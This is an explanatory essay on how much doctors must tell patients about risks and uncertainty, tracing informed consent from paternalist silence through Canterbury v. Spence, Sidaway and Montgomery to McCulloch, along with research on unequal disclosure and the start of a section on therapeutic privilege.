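# Telling patients about uncertainty: what medical ethics allows doctors to adapt or withhold, and what AI assistants should take from it

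## What must a doctor tell a patient before treatment?

Informed consent is a capable patient's voluntary agreement to treatment, given after the doctor has explained what the patient needs to know to decide. Medical ethics and the law both require it. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, a surgeon who operates without any consent may commit battery, the same civil wrong as an unwanted blow, while a surgeon who obtains consent but does not disclose important information may be liable for negligence.

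No doctor can tell a patient everything, and few explain an operation to every patient in the same words. A retired nurse and a frightened nineteen-year-old will probably hear different accounts of the same procedure. Some of these differences help patients decide, while others take the decision away from them. To tell them apart, we first need to establish what a doctor owes every patient.

### The parts of informed consent

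Ethicists usually break informed consent into capacity, disclosure, understanding and voluntariness. Patients have capacity if they can take in the relevant facts, see how those facts apply to their own case, reason from them and express a choice. Disclosure is what the doctor tells the patient, and understanding is what the patient grasps of it, which may be much less. Voluntariness means that nobody, including staff and family, coerces or manipulates the patient into the choice.

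In *Informed Consent* (1981, revised in 2006 and 2016), an opinion in its code of ethics, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors to assess whether the patient can understand the information and decide independently. Doctors should then explain the diagnosis "when known", the nature and purpose of the proposed treatment, and the burdens, risks and expected benefits of every option, including no treatment. In an emergency, if the patient cannot take part in the decision and nobody with authority to decide for them is available, the doctor may treat first and explain afterwards.

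A signed form does little to establish that consent was informed and voluntary, because a patient may sign without having followed the explanation or under pressure from a relative. The AMA's ethics council suggested in 2006 that doctors check understanding, for example by asking patients to repeat what they have heard.

These requirements rest on the principles of autonomy, a person's authority over their own life and body, and beneficence, the doctor's obligation to act for the patient's good. The two principles usually support the same action, but they conflict when a doctor believes that an operation is plainly best and keeps quiet about a risk so that the patient will not refuse. Ethicists call this paternalism, which means overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's good.

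### From silence to disclosure

For a long time the medical profession considered such silence good practice. The AMA's ethics council traced this attitude to the Hippocratic tradition, in which doctors owed patients care according to the doctors' own judgement, and to Thomas Percival's *Medical Ethics*. Percival's book, a founding text of the field in the West, recommended withholding distressing news. The AMA's first code, adopted in 1847, gave doctors a "sacred duty" to "avoid all things which have a tendency to discourage the patient".

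More than a century later, doctors still handled cancer diagnoses in much the same way. *Communication*, by Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, describes a survey that Donald Oken published in 1961. Of the physicians who answered his questionnaire at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, 90% preferred not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. Even those who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy". The doctors said they had learned this policy from experience, but their other answers suggested that they had adopted it before they had that experience, for emotional and personal reasons.

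But in a 1950 survey that Tomori and colleagues also describe, 89 of 100 cancer patients said they preferred to know, as did 82 of 100 patients without known cancer. The doctors still saw themselves as acting in their patients' interests. On the paternalist view, whatever was medically best for a patient was best for the patient overall, so a patient's wish to know counted for little in itself.

Doctors' stated preferences later reversed. Novack, Plumer and colleagues (1979), in *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, sent Oken's questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients their diagnosis. A response rate of 38% is low, and doctors who favoured openness may have been more likely to reply. But non-response cannot account for the whole change. Even if all 435 who didn't reply had preferred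 not to tell, about 37% of the staff would still have favoured telling, compared with at most 10% of Oken's respondents. The two hospitals differed, so the exact size of the shift is uncertain. Both surveys also recorded only what doctors said they preferred and did not check what they did in practice.

Novack and colleagues were not especially pleased with their result. Doctors in both 1961 and 1977 named clinical experience as the main basis of their policy, but the two groups drew opposite conclusions from it. Neither group relied on studies of how disclosure affects patients.

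### Canterbury v. Spence

Between the two surveys, an American court considered who should decide how much a patient is told. Jerry Canterbury, a nineteen-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, saw William Spence, a neurosurgeon in Washington, about pain between his shoulder blades. In February 1959 Spence performed a laminectomy, which removes the arch at the back of a vertebra, to correct what he suspected was a ruptured disc. By Canterbury's account, Spence mentioned no risk. Canterbury's mother asked over the telephone whether the operation was serious, and Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". She signed a consent form when she arrived at the hospital, after the operation was over.

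A day later Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial in 1968. Spence testified that paralysis could be expected in about one per cent of laminectomies, even without a fall. He did not think it was good practice to tell patients this, because it might deter them from surgery they needed or upset them enough to harm the results. The trial judge directed verdicts for both Spence and the hospital, ruling that Canterbury had produced no medical evidence that Spence was negligent and no medical testimony that the hospital's care after the operation had caused his injuries.

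In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia reversed that ruling and ordered a new trial. Most American courts at the time asked whether doctors in the community customarily disclosed the risk in question. Judge Spottswood Robinson, who wrote the opinion, rejected that test for several reasons. He doubted that any such custom existed. Courts might mistake the absence of a practice for a practice of silence, and doctors called as witnesses might present their own opinions as the profession's. Patients also vary so much that a general habit of omission could hardly justify an omission in a particular case. Most importantly, the test let doctors decide what to disclose, when the purpose of disclosure was to protect the patient's "right to determine what shall be done with his own body".

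Robinson replaced medical custom with materiality as the test for which risks a doctor must disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to find it significant in deciding about the treatment. Severity counts as well as frequency, so a very small chance of death or serious disablement may be material. The doctor must also explain the alternatives and what is likely to happen without treatment. The D.C. Circuit declined to require literally "full" disclosure, so doctors need not list every remote hazard or warn of dangers, such as infection, that people of average sophistication already know about. Medical experts would normally still have to establish how large a risk is, but a jury could decide without them whether a risk of that size would matter to a patient. The court also kept a narrow exception,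 called therapeutic privilege, for disclosures that would themselves harm the patient.

To be compensated for a breach of this duty, the patient must also show that the undisclosed risk came about and that a prudent person in the same position would have refused the treatment if properly told. The court chose this objective test because a patient who has already been injured can do little more than guess what he or she would have decided beforehand. Canterbury's case changed the rule for later patients, but he lost at the second trial.

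### Three standards of disclosure

Courts and regulators have measured disclosure in three ways:

| Standard | What the doctor must disclose | Who is in a position to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | What doctors customarily disclose | Other doctors |
| Reasonable patient | What a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant | A judge or jury |
| Particular patient | What this patient would find significant | The patient, provided the doctor asks |

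Suppose a thyroid operation carries a small risk of lasting hoarseness. Under the professional standard, the surgeon mentions the risk if surgeons generally do. Under the reasonable-patient standard, the surgeon must mention it if an ordinary person facing the operation would care. That threshold drops if the surgeon knows that the patient sings for a living, because that is part of the patient's position. If the patient is instead an accountant whose favorite part of the week is Sunday choir, she would care about slight hoarseness even though a reasonable accountant might not, and only the particular-patient standard clearly protects her.

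The D.C. Circuit accepted that this last standard would be best for patients but declined to impose it, because doctors could hardly know what each patient privately considered important. They would have to guess, and would be liable if they guessed wrong, even though negligence law judges people by what they could foresee. This objection is much weaker when a doctor can find out by asking the patient.

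The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to explore each patient's values and priorities. In its current guidance, *Decision making and consent*, in force since November 2020, the GMC warns doctors against relying on assumptions about what a patient wants to know or how much weight the patient gives to different outcomes. Doctors should ask questions that draw out what matters to the patient. They should then usually disclose the recognised risks that anyone in the patient's position would want to know, and any others that this patient would consider significant "for any reason". They should also discuss any risk of serious harm, however unlikely. The UK Supreme Court had already combined the two patient-centred standards in 2015, in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*.

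By 2016 nearly half of American states had adopted the reasonable-patient standard, and many of the others still judge disclosure by professional practice. A patient's legal right to the same information may therefore depend on the state.

### When the doctor does not know

Although Spence could give a figure for the risk of paralysis, he testified that neither he nor the physicians he consulted were certain what underlying condition was affecting Canterbury's spine. The court's opinion concentrates on risks, but doubt about the diagnosis can matter just as much to someone deciding whether to have an operation.

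"Uncertainty" covers several different problems in medicine. *Varieties of uncertainty in health care* (Han, Klein and Arora, 2011) classifies uncertainty by its source, the issue it concerns and the person who has it. Several later studies have borrowed this classification. *Uncertainty in health care* (Han, Babrow and colleagues, 2019) restates it, with probability, ambiguity and complexity as the three sources of uncertainty.

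Probability is the randomness of future events. It remains even when researchers know the overall rate well, because the rate does not show which patients will be affected. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* is a study of consultations in memory clinics. In a typical case, a clinician told a 70-year-old man with mild cognitive impairment (a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia) that about half of such patients develop dementia within three to four years. About half of the expressions of uncertainty in the study concerned probability.

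Ambiguity arises when information about a probability is missing, unreliable or imprecise. Han and colleagues give the example of a treatment whose chance of helping is somewhere between 10% and 30%, rather than simply 20%. Patients face similar uncertainty when trials contradict one another. Han and colleagues concede that their scheme does not list conflicting evidence separately, but other researchers who use the scheme classify it as ambiguity.

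Complexity can make even sound information hard to use. A patient considering a blood thinner has to weigh the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, and both risks change with age and other illnesses.

An unclear diagnosis belongs to a different part of the scheme. *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents* summarises the issues that people can be uncertain about as scientific (diagnosis, prognosis, causes and treatment), practical, such as how the system of care will work, or personal, such as what an illness will do to a patient's relationships. Doubt about a diagnosis often comes from ambiguity. In one of the memory-clinic consultations, a clinician told a 69-year-old woman that there was "too little information yet to determine what is going on".

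These differences affect what a patient can sensibly do. The 69-year-old woman might wait for another test before making plans. Doctors can't offer the 70-year-old man such a test based on the 50% figure alone. A patient facing the 10% to 30% range would need better research, which may not arrive in time.

The third part of the classification, whose uncertainty it is, bears most directly on disclosure. Han and colleagues define uncertainty as the conscious awareness of one's own ignorance. Most doctors use the word more loosely, for whatever is not known about a diagnosis, an outcome or the evidence. The stricter definition makes clear that when a doctor keeps doubts private, the patient is not uncertain and may be wrongly confident. Han and colleagues note that this mismatch often arises because physicians are reluctant to reveal scientific uncertainty.

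### The duty to disclose uncertainty

A doubt is material, in the same sense as a risk, if it would probably affect the patient's decision. A patient who believes that a scan has confirmed a tumour may agree to surgery at once, but might ask for a biopsy first if told that the mass could be a harmless cyst.

The GMC says doctors should usually tell patients about uncertainties in the diagnosis or prognosis and the options for investigating further. Doctors should explain when they are unsure of the diagnosis or of the effect a treatment might have, and when the evidence on benefits and harms is unclear. If a doctor cannot answer a question, they must explain whether the doubt is their own or the matter is "inherently uncertain". A second opinion might help if the doubt is the doctor's own, but would probably add little otherwise.

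Some doubts clear up only after treatment begins, so the GMC also asks doctors to discuss in advance how they will monitor the effect and review the decision, and what the patient might prefer if things don't go as hoped. The law firm Bevan Brittan, in *Decision making and consent*, pointed out that the paragraphs on uncertainty were a new section in the 2020 guidance. The AMA's list of what to disclose has no separate entry for uncertainty. It includes the diagnosis "when known", which allows for cases where doctors don't have one, but it gives no guidance on what to do in those cases.

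Conversations like these come close to shared decision making, in which doctor and patient exchange evidence and values and choose an option together. NHS England's *Decision making and consent* calls both shared decision making and consent fundamental to good medical practice. Models of shared decision making differ in how much of the decision each party makes.

### Adapting the presentation and adapting the claim

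Doctors can meet these requirements without giving every patient the same explanation. The GMC tells doctors to tailor the discussion to each patient and to share information in a way the patient can understand. The AMA likewise asks doctors to disclose information in keeping with the patient's preferences.

Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating Uncertainty From Limitations in Quality of Evidence to the Public*, wrote several versions of a short text about Oroxil, an invented drug for tinnitus, or ringing in the ears. They wanted to test how members of the German public respond to different degrees of stated uncertainty. One version reads: "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus." A doctor might reword it in any of these ways:

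| Wording | What has changed |
|---|---|
| "The research so far suggests that this medicine may quieten the ringing in your ears." | Vocabulary |
| "Studies indicate that Oroxil may reduce tinnitus. Only a small number of people took part in them." | Amount of detail |
| "Studies show that Oroxil can reduce tinnitus." | Stated confidence |
| "Oroxil gets rid of tinnitus." | What the sentence asserts, and the stated confidence |

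The first two rewordings change only how the claim is presented. A doctor may change the vocabulary, order, length, timing and detail to suit the listener, provided that the claim and the confidence attached to it stay the same. The last two rewordings change the claim itself, so if a doctor gives them to an anxious patient, or to one who left school early, and keeps the cautious version for a patient with a science degree, the two patients are making decisions based on different accounts of the same evidence.

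The third wording, which Büchter and colleagues used as their "effect shown" version, changes "indicate" to "show" and "may" to "can", and so presents a tentative finding as established. It is no plainer than the original and barely shorter. The changes look harmless, and a doctor could make them without meaning to mislead anybody.

Doctors can tell two patients different things without making this kind of change. An elderly smoker and a healthy thirty-year-old should hear different figures for the risk of an anaesthetic, because their risks differ. The GMC expects doctors to explain how a patient's own clinical circumstances alter the probabilities. A surgeon also isn't adapting the claim by mentioning hoarseness to the accountant who sings in a choir but not to a patient who has shown no interest in his voice, as long as the risk is neither serious nor one that most people would want to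 know about. If the second patient asked about hoarseness, he would be entitled to the same answer as the accountant.

Shortening an explanation is harder to classify. A doctor who leaves out the reason for a doubt, such as the small size of the studies, removes only detail, but leaving out the doubt itself changes the stated confidence, even if everything the doctor still says is true. Spence's reply to Canterbury's mother was brief and easy to understand, but it gave no indication of the one per cent risk of paralysis that he later described to the court.

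## May an educated patient be told more than an uneducated one?

In October 1974, two years after the D.C. Circuit ruled for Canterbury, a London neurosurgeon performed another laminectomy without warning the patient that it might damage her spinal cord. Mrs Sidaway had persistent pain in her right arm and shoulder and her left forearm. The surgeon, Murray Falconer, had operated on her neck for similar pain in 1960, and that pain had eventually gone. This time he had to work within three millimetres of the cord to free a nerve. He operated competently, but the operation damaged the cord and left Mrs Sidaway partly paralysed.

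Falconer died before the trial, so the judge had to reconstruct the conversation mainly from Falconer's usual practice. He found that Falconer had probably mentioned possible damage to a nerve root, but had not mentioned the risk to the spinal cord or said that the operation was a matter of choice. One surgeon put the combined risk of the two injuries at one to two per cent, and the risk to the cord alone was below one per cent. Mrs Sidaway's own expert said he would have warned her about possible weakness in the legs, but agreed that a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have done so.

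That concession defeated her claim under the test that English courts then used. The Bolam test, from a 1957 case, protects a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors act differently. In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether this test governed warnings as well as diagnosis and treatment. All five judges dismissed Mrs Sidaway's appeal but disagreed about what doctors had to tell patients who did not ask.

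### Lord Diplock and the patient who asks

Lord Diplock applied the Bolam test to warnings without qualification. In his view, a doctor owes each patient a single duty of skill and care, which courts cannot divide into diagnosis, treatment and advice with a different rule for each. Deciding which risks to volunteer, and how to word them, takes professional judgement because a warning affects the patient. He thought its only possible effect was to deter patients from treatment the doctor believed was in their interest.

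Lord Diplock also explained why judges might find the American rule attractive. A judge naturally wants to hear about any risk he does not already know of from his "general knowledge as a highly educated man of experience". Lord Diplock did not think this unreasonable. If a patient showed the same attitude by asking questions, he said, the doctor would no doubt tell him whatever he wanted to know. A patient who asked nothing could expect only what responsible doctors chose to volunteer.

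Strictly speaking, this distinguishes patients who ask from patients who don't, and a bricklayer who asked would be entitled to the same answer as a judge. But Lord Diplock knew that education affects what people know about medicine. American and Canadian courts had excused doctors from mentioning the general dangers of surgery, partly because patients could be expected to know of them. He thought it unrealistic to assume this of all patients "from the highest to the lowest standard of education or intelligence". He was surely right, and could have concluded that doctors should explain more to patients who know less. Instead he treated it as a reason to reject the doctrine of informed consent, which left those patients with whatever warning the profession thought proper.

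Three of the other judges also gave weight to patients' questions. Lord Bridge, with whom Lord Keith agreed, said that a doctor must answer a specific question truthfully and as fully as the patient requires. Lord Templeman thought that a simple description of the operation should have alerted Mrs Sidaway to the danger, and that she could have asked for more detail. Lord Bridge worried that some patients might attach too much importance to a remote risk if a doctor volunteered it. He also thought that nobody could predict what a judge would expect a "reasonable person" to want to know. Even so, he would have let a court overrule medical custom if disclosing a risk was so obviously necessary to an informed choice that no prudent doctor would leave it out, such as a ten per cent risk that an operation would cause a stroke.

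Lord Scarman began from the patient's right to decide. A doctor is concerned with health and the relief of pain, he said, but a patient may also have a family, a business or other commitments to consider, and the doctor may know little about them. Medical opinion therefore couldn't settle what the patient needed to hear. He would have adopted the reasonable-patient standard from *Canterbury*.

He thought a doctor's ethical duty depended on what the particular patient would find significant. But he considered this too subjective for a court to apply, so he settled for the "prudent patient" test. He still voted against Mrs Sidaway under that test, because her evidence did not show that a prudent patient would have found a risk of less than one per cent significant, and nobody knew how Falconer had assessed her.

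### Nadine Montgomery

Nadine Montgomery, the patient in the case that eventually displaced Lord Diplock's approach, would have had little trouble following a technical explanation. She had a degree in molecular biology and worked for a pharmaceutical company, and her mother and sister were both general practitioners. In 1999 she was expecting her first baby under the care of Dina McLellan, a consultant obstetrician at Bellshill Maternity Hospital in Lanarkshire.

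Mrs Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes. Diabetic women tend to have larger babies, often with much of the extra weight around the shoulders, so the shoulders may get stuck behind the mother's pelvis after the head comes out. This emergency is called shoulder dystocia, and the risk for diabetic mothers is 9–10%.

According to evidence the UK Supreme Court later described in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), staff can resolve about 70% of these emergencies by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, the doctor may push the baby's head back inside for an emergency caesarean, or cut through the joint at the front of the pelvis. About 11% of the mothers have a haemorrhage after the birth, and 3.8% have the most severe kind of tear. When the mother is diabetic, the risk of injury to the nerves of the baby's arm is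 about 0.2%. The risk that the umbilical cord will catch against the pelvis and cut off the baby's oxygen is below 0.1%.

McLellan told Mrs Montgomery that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention the risk of shoulder dystocia, which McLellan accepted was high at 9–10%. She didn't mention it because she thought a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely, and because she expected that most diabetic women would ask for a caesarean if they knew, which she thought was "not in the maternal interests".

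She also left an important uncertainty out of her own calculation. After a scan at 36 weeks, she estimated that the baby would weigh 3.9 kg at birth. Doctors usually offered diabetic women a caesarean at an estimated 4.5 kg, but McLellan had lowered the threshold to 4 kg because Mrs Montgomery was small. She knew that ultrasound estimates could be off by 10% in either direction, which gives a range of 3.51 to 4.29 kg. She disregarded this margin because, she said, taking it into account would mean performing caesareans on "virtually all diabetics".

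McLellan also estimated the weight for the wrong day. She calculated it for 38 weeks, although she had already arranged to induce labour at 38 weeks and five days. She accepted in court that an estimate for the right day would have exceeded 4 kg (the baby weighed 4.25 kg), so Mrs Montgomery would have qualified for a caesarean under McLellan's own rule even without allowing for the margin of error.

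Mrs Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she was worried about the baby's size and whether she could deliver it vaginally. McLellan cancelled a further scan because she felt information about size was making her patient anxious. She advised that a vaginal delivery should be possible and that they could turn to a caesarean if labour went badly. McLellan said she would have explained shoulder dystocia if Mrs Montgomery had asked "specifically about exact risks".

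The baby's shoulders stuck, and he spent twelve minutes partly delivered, with little or no oxygen. He survived with a paralysed arm and cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs. A planned caesarean would have avoided both injuries. The Scottish courts nevertheless found no negligence, because other doctors supported McLellan's silence and Mrs Montgomery had expressed only general concerns. Lord Eassie, an appeal judge, thought that too much information in reply to such concerns might "confuse or alarm" a patient.

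### Why the patient should not have to ask

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed these decisions. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed, who wrote the main judgment, thought it a mistake to make so much depend on whether the patient asked a question, because she may not know that there is anything to ask about. The doctor had to tell a patient how often babies' shoulders get stuck if she asked, but a patient who had never heard of this problem could only say that her baby seemed very big. The rule therefore gave less information to patients who knew less, although they needed it most.

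Lord Kerr and Lord Reed also objected that the rule forced courts to draw very fine distinctions between questions and expressions of concern, as the Scottish judges had done. They said it also ignored the time pressure in surgeries and hospitals, and the fact that most patients feel at least a little intimidated by doctors. Mrs Montgomery's case supports them, because she was a science graduate with two doctors in her immediate family and still didn't ask the question that would have got her an answer.

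In *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia had found a logical flaw in the same rule. If what a doctor must disclose depends only on medical opinion, a patient's question should make no difference, because it does not change that opinion. If the question does create a duty to answer, the duty must come from something else, presumably the patient's interest in knowing, which she has whether or not she asks.

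The Australian court also found a way to account for the particular patient's concerns, which Lord Scarman had thought too difficult. The patient in *Rogers*, already blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about risks but was not told of the risk of blindness in the other. The court held that a doctor must meet the reasonable-patient standard and must also disclose anything the doctor knows, or should know, would matter to this particular patient. Doctors therefore do not have to guess at concerns they had no way of discovering.

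The Supreme Court adopted both parts of this test. A British doctor must now take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any material risks of the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed added that whether a risk is material depends on its nature as well as how likely it is, how it would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefits of the treatment, and what the alternatives are.

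This changed which figures mattered in Mrs Montgomery's case. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the tiny chance of grave injury to the baby. The Supreme Court considered the 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, which was itself an emergency with serious risks for the mother. It compared this with a planned caesarean, which carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby. It also concluded that she would probably have chosen the caesarean, relying heavily on McLellan's own evidence that she would have.

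### What education may and may not change

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed wrote in the judgment that it had always been doubtful to generalise that patients were ignorant of medicine and unable to understand it. They thought Lord Diplock had implicitly admitted this by making an exception for educated men like himself. By 2015 patients could consult the internet, support groups and the leaflets that the law requires with medicines. The judges said it was now "manifestly untenable" for the law to assume by default that patients were ignorant.

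Patients can be well informed in general and still not know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of shoulder dystocia can usually understand it once a doctor explains it, so her lack of knowledge is a reason to tell her.

The doctor has to explain the risk in a way the patient can understand. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed said that a doctor does not fulfil this duty by "bombarding" a patient with technical information she cannot reasonably be expected to grasp, or by routinely demanding a signature. They accepted that doctors need skill to judge how best to explain a risk. Doctors normally cannot use the same judgement to decide whether to mention the risk at all. This is close to the distinction between adapting the presentation and adapting the claim.

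Under the test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would find it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that it would matter to this patient. The doctor must disclose both kinds. Although the judges did not spell this out, it follows that learning more about a patient can only add to what the doctor must disclose. If she mentions her Sunday choir, for instance, the doctor may have to tell her about more risks, but must still disclose every risk that a reasonable person in her position would find significant. The doctor therefore cannot omit a material risk because of a belief that she would not understand it. The exceptions are for emergencies, for patients who decline the information and for disclosures that would seriously harm the patient's health, and none of them depends on schooling.

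Elspeth Reid, a legal scholar at Edinburgh, was less sure that the court had settled the matter. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board and the Rights of the Reasonable Patient* (2015), she pointed out that the judges had noted Mrs Montgomery's intelligence, her degree and her medical relatives. She asked whether doctors owed less to patients with no scientific qualifications if these details were part of "the patient's position".

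The judgment leaves some room for this reading, because Lord Kerr and Lord Reed said that materiality was sensitive to "the characteristics of the patient". But it would defeat their argument about asking, which was that patients who know little need information most. It is also hard to see why a degree in molecular biology would make someone care more about a severe tear or a disabled child. The better interpretation is that a patient's position includes facts that affect how much a risk matters to her, such as her diabetes, height or blindness in one eye. This is an inference from the court's reasoning, however, since the court did not have to decide a case about an uneducated patient.

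Education might even reduce what a doctor has to say. If doctors need not warn of commonly known dangers, a surgeon could reasonably be brief about infection with a retired theatre nurse, provided the surgeon was fairly sure she knew the risk. With a patient who has never been in hospital, Lord Diplock's observation about education is a good reason to explain the general dangers too.

The error in the weight estimate shows how this would work with uncertainty. The Supreme Court did not base its decision on the missing margin of error, but the margin was relevant to someone choosing between two kinds of delivery, because it meant the baby could weigh well over the threshold for offering a caesarean. With Mrs Montgomery, McLellan could have discussed measurement error and given the range in kilograms. With a woman who had left school at sixteen, she could have said that the scan might be wrong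 by nearly 400 grams either way, and that she would offer a caesarean if the baby was at the heavier end. Both women would know how far to trust the estimate and why it mattered.

### Objections to the ruling

Lord Kerr and Lord Reed considered several objections, including that some patients would rather trust their doctors than hear about everything that might go wrong. They replied that such patients may decline the information. Another objection was that consultations are too short. The judges answered that the GMC had long asked doctors for broadly the same thing, and that a legal duty would make even hurried or uncommunicative doctors stop and have the discussion. They added that doctors in other countries had presumably adjusted to similar rules.

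Critics also feared more litigation and more defensive medicine, in which doctors choose whatever seems legally safest. The judges thought that patients who understood the risks and made the choice themselves might be less inclined to sue when treatment failed. They conceded that the outcome of cases that did reach court would be harder to predict, but accepted this as a consequence of protecting patients from risks they would have chosen to avoid. They also said that respect for patients' dignity required this protection.

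Reid found some of these answers optimistic. A dissatisfied patient can still claim that a long discussion with her doctor was inadequate. Lord Kerr and Lord Reed had compared reluctant healthcare providers to manufacturers of bottled drinks, who presumably disliked it when the courts first made them answerable to consumers. Reid observed that manufacturers can raise their prices to pay for cleaner bottles, but a health board cannot easily find money for longer consultations. She also worried that doctors might come to think they had to disclose every risk of natural delivery, which could lead to many needless caesareans.

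The shortage of time is probably the most serious of these problems for patients with little education. A margin of error may take longer to explain to someone unfamiliar with the idea, and a doctor with ten minutes may be tempted to leave it out. The law forbids this if the information is material, but it does not give doctors more time. The possible increase in caesareans is a weaker reason to withhold information. A doctor who thinks a caesarean unwise can say so and explain why, which is what the Supreme Court said McLellan should have done.

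### Which alternatives must a doctor mention?

The duty to mention reasonable alternatives left open who decides which ones are reasonable. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court returned that decision to doctors. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, had been in hospital twice with chest pain. The cardiologist, Dr Labinjoh, considered pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, but had no clear diagnosis. When she saw him during his second stay, he said he had no pain, so she did not think it appropriate to prescribe anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and did not discuss them with him. He went home on 6 April 2012 and died of a cardiac arrest the next day.

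Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, but a responsible body of opinion supported Labinjoh. The patient's family argued that a court should decide whether an alternative was reasonable, just as it decides whether a risk is material. Otherwise, their counsel said, what patients were told would depend on which doctor they saw. The judges disagreed because they considered choosing clinically suitable treatments a matter of professional skill, so the Bolam test applied.

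Lord Hamblen and Lord Burrows illustrated this with a diagnosis with ten possible treatments. If the doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion agrees, he need not mention the other six. He must still explain all four, including the ones he does not recommend, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. If doing nothing is also reasonable, he must explain that too. The Supreme Court thought a wider duty could oblige doctors to describe treatments they considered unsuitable, and that it could overload patients with information and leave doctors unsure what the law required.

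These are good reasons for not reciting all ten. But the ruling restores, for treatments, some of the advantage to educated patients that *Montgomery* had removed for risks. A patient who has read about one of the other six can ask why the doctor ruled it out, or seek another doctor who would offer it. Without that reading, a patient may never learn that responsible doctors disagree.

### Do doctors tell some patients less?

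Lord Kerr and Lord Reed suspected that, when the profession sets the standard for disclosure, some differences in what patients are told come from doctors' attitudes about how much respect they owe their patients. Researchers have recorded consultations to test whether the information doctors give varies with the patient.

Siminoff, Graham and Gordon (2006), in *Cancer communication patterns and the influence of patient characteristics*, audiotaped the first meetings between 58 oncologists and 405 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer at 14 practices, and interviewed the patients and doctors immediately before and after. Communication differed by every patient characteristic they studied, including education, income, age and race, and racial differences appeared in almost every category of communication. The researchers worried that less educated, poorer, older and minority women might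 have a less adequate basis for their decisions.

Recordings are better evidence than patients' memories, but a difference between two recorded conversations can have several causes. An oncologist may volunteer less to a woman who left school early, or the woman may ask less, and each can cause the other. Siminoff and colleagues also suggested that patients from different groups may need education tailored to them. Under *Montgomery*, that would justify explaining the same risks differently, but not explaining fewer of them.

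Research on race has found a similar pattern. *What Do Placebo and Nocebo Effects Have to Do With Health Equity?*, a 2021 review, cites a study of medical visits in which doctors were 23% more verbally dominant with Black patients than with White patients, meaning roughly that they did more of the talking, and 33% less patient-centred in their communication. The review also cites research in which Black patients received less information and asked fewer questions. This is more direct evidence about disclosure than the figures on conversational style, because a doctor who talks more might also disclose more. If doctors wait for questions, as they could under *Sidaway*, patients who ask fewer questions would be told less.

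In *Medical Mistrust Among Black Patients with Serious Illness* (2024), many participants felt strongly that healthcare workers sometimes hid information from them. One woman described having to rephrase her questions to suit each doctor, because "some people may not be getting the full truth". Her account cannot establish what her doctors left out, but it shows how much work a patient may have to do when information depends on asking.

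Unlike some other studies, *Patient and Clinician Characteristics Associated With Secure Message Content* (2021) found no difference by race in how often patients sought or shared information in online messages to their clinicians. The researchers suggested that patients who choose to send messages online may already trust their clinicians. Writing a message at home may also be less intimidating than questioning a doctor face to face, although the study did not test that.

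Patients' preferences could partly explain why doctors tell educated patients more. According to *Communication in cancer care*, a 2014 overview, more educated patients tend to prefer more detail about their prognosis. In a survey of cancer inpatients, *Barriers and factors associated with patient-centered communication in oncology inpatients*, those with more education also reported a greater need for information. Doctors who respond to what each patient wants would then tell educated patients more on average, without treating anyone unfairly.

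But average preferences are a poor guide to what an individual patient wants. Some people who left school at sixteen want every figure, and some professors want none, so the doctor still has to ask. People may also report less need for information because they do not know what information exists, the same problem that arises when doctors wait for patients to ask questions.

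## May a doctor withhold information that could harm the patient?

William Spence did not mention the risk of paralysis, partly because patients might refuse an operation they needed, and partly because they might become so upset that the operation went badly. The judges in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* rejected the first reason. The second is harder to dismiss, because doctors also have a duty not to injure their patients, and occasionally the information itself might cause injury.

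Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's claimed right to withhold material information when disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. British courts call it the therapeutic exception.

Doctors may also treat patients without a full explanation in an emergency, when the patient lacks capacity, or when the patient declines to be told, but none of these exceptions is therapeutic privilege. Suppose surgery to repair a bulging artery in a woman's brain could cause a stroke. If she arrives unconscious and will die without the operation, the surgeon can operate first and explain later. If advanced dementia prevents her from following the explanation, the surgeon must turn to whoever has legal authority to decide for her. If she asks not to hear about the risks, she has waived her right to that information. The surgeon needs therapeutic privilege only if she is awake, capable and willing to listen,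 and he withholds the risk of stroke because he thinks hearing about it would seriously harm her.

The AMA's ethics council set much the same limits in 2006. It added that the privilege does not cover a doctor's own mistakes, so a surgeon who damages a nerve cannot hide the injury to spare the patient distress.

### What the courts allow

American judges recognised such a privilege before *Canterbury*. In *The Ill-Informed*, an article on the exception in several common-law countries, Cave quotes a 1960 Kansas Supreme Court decision. The court thought a doctor could probably withhold a cancer diagnosis if hearing it would seriously jeopardise the recovery of an "unstable, temperamental or severely depressed patient".

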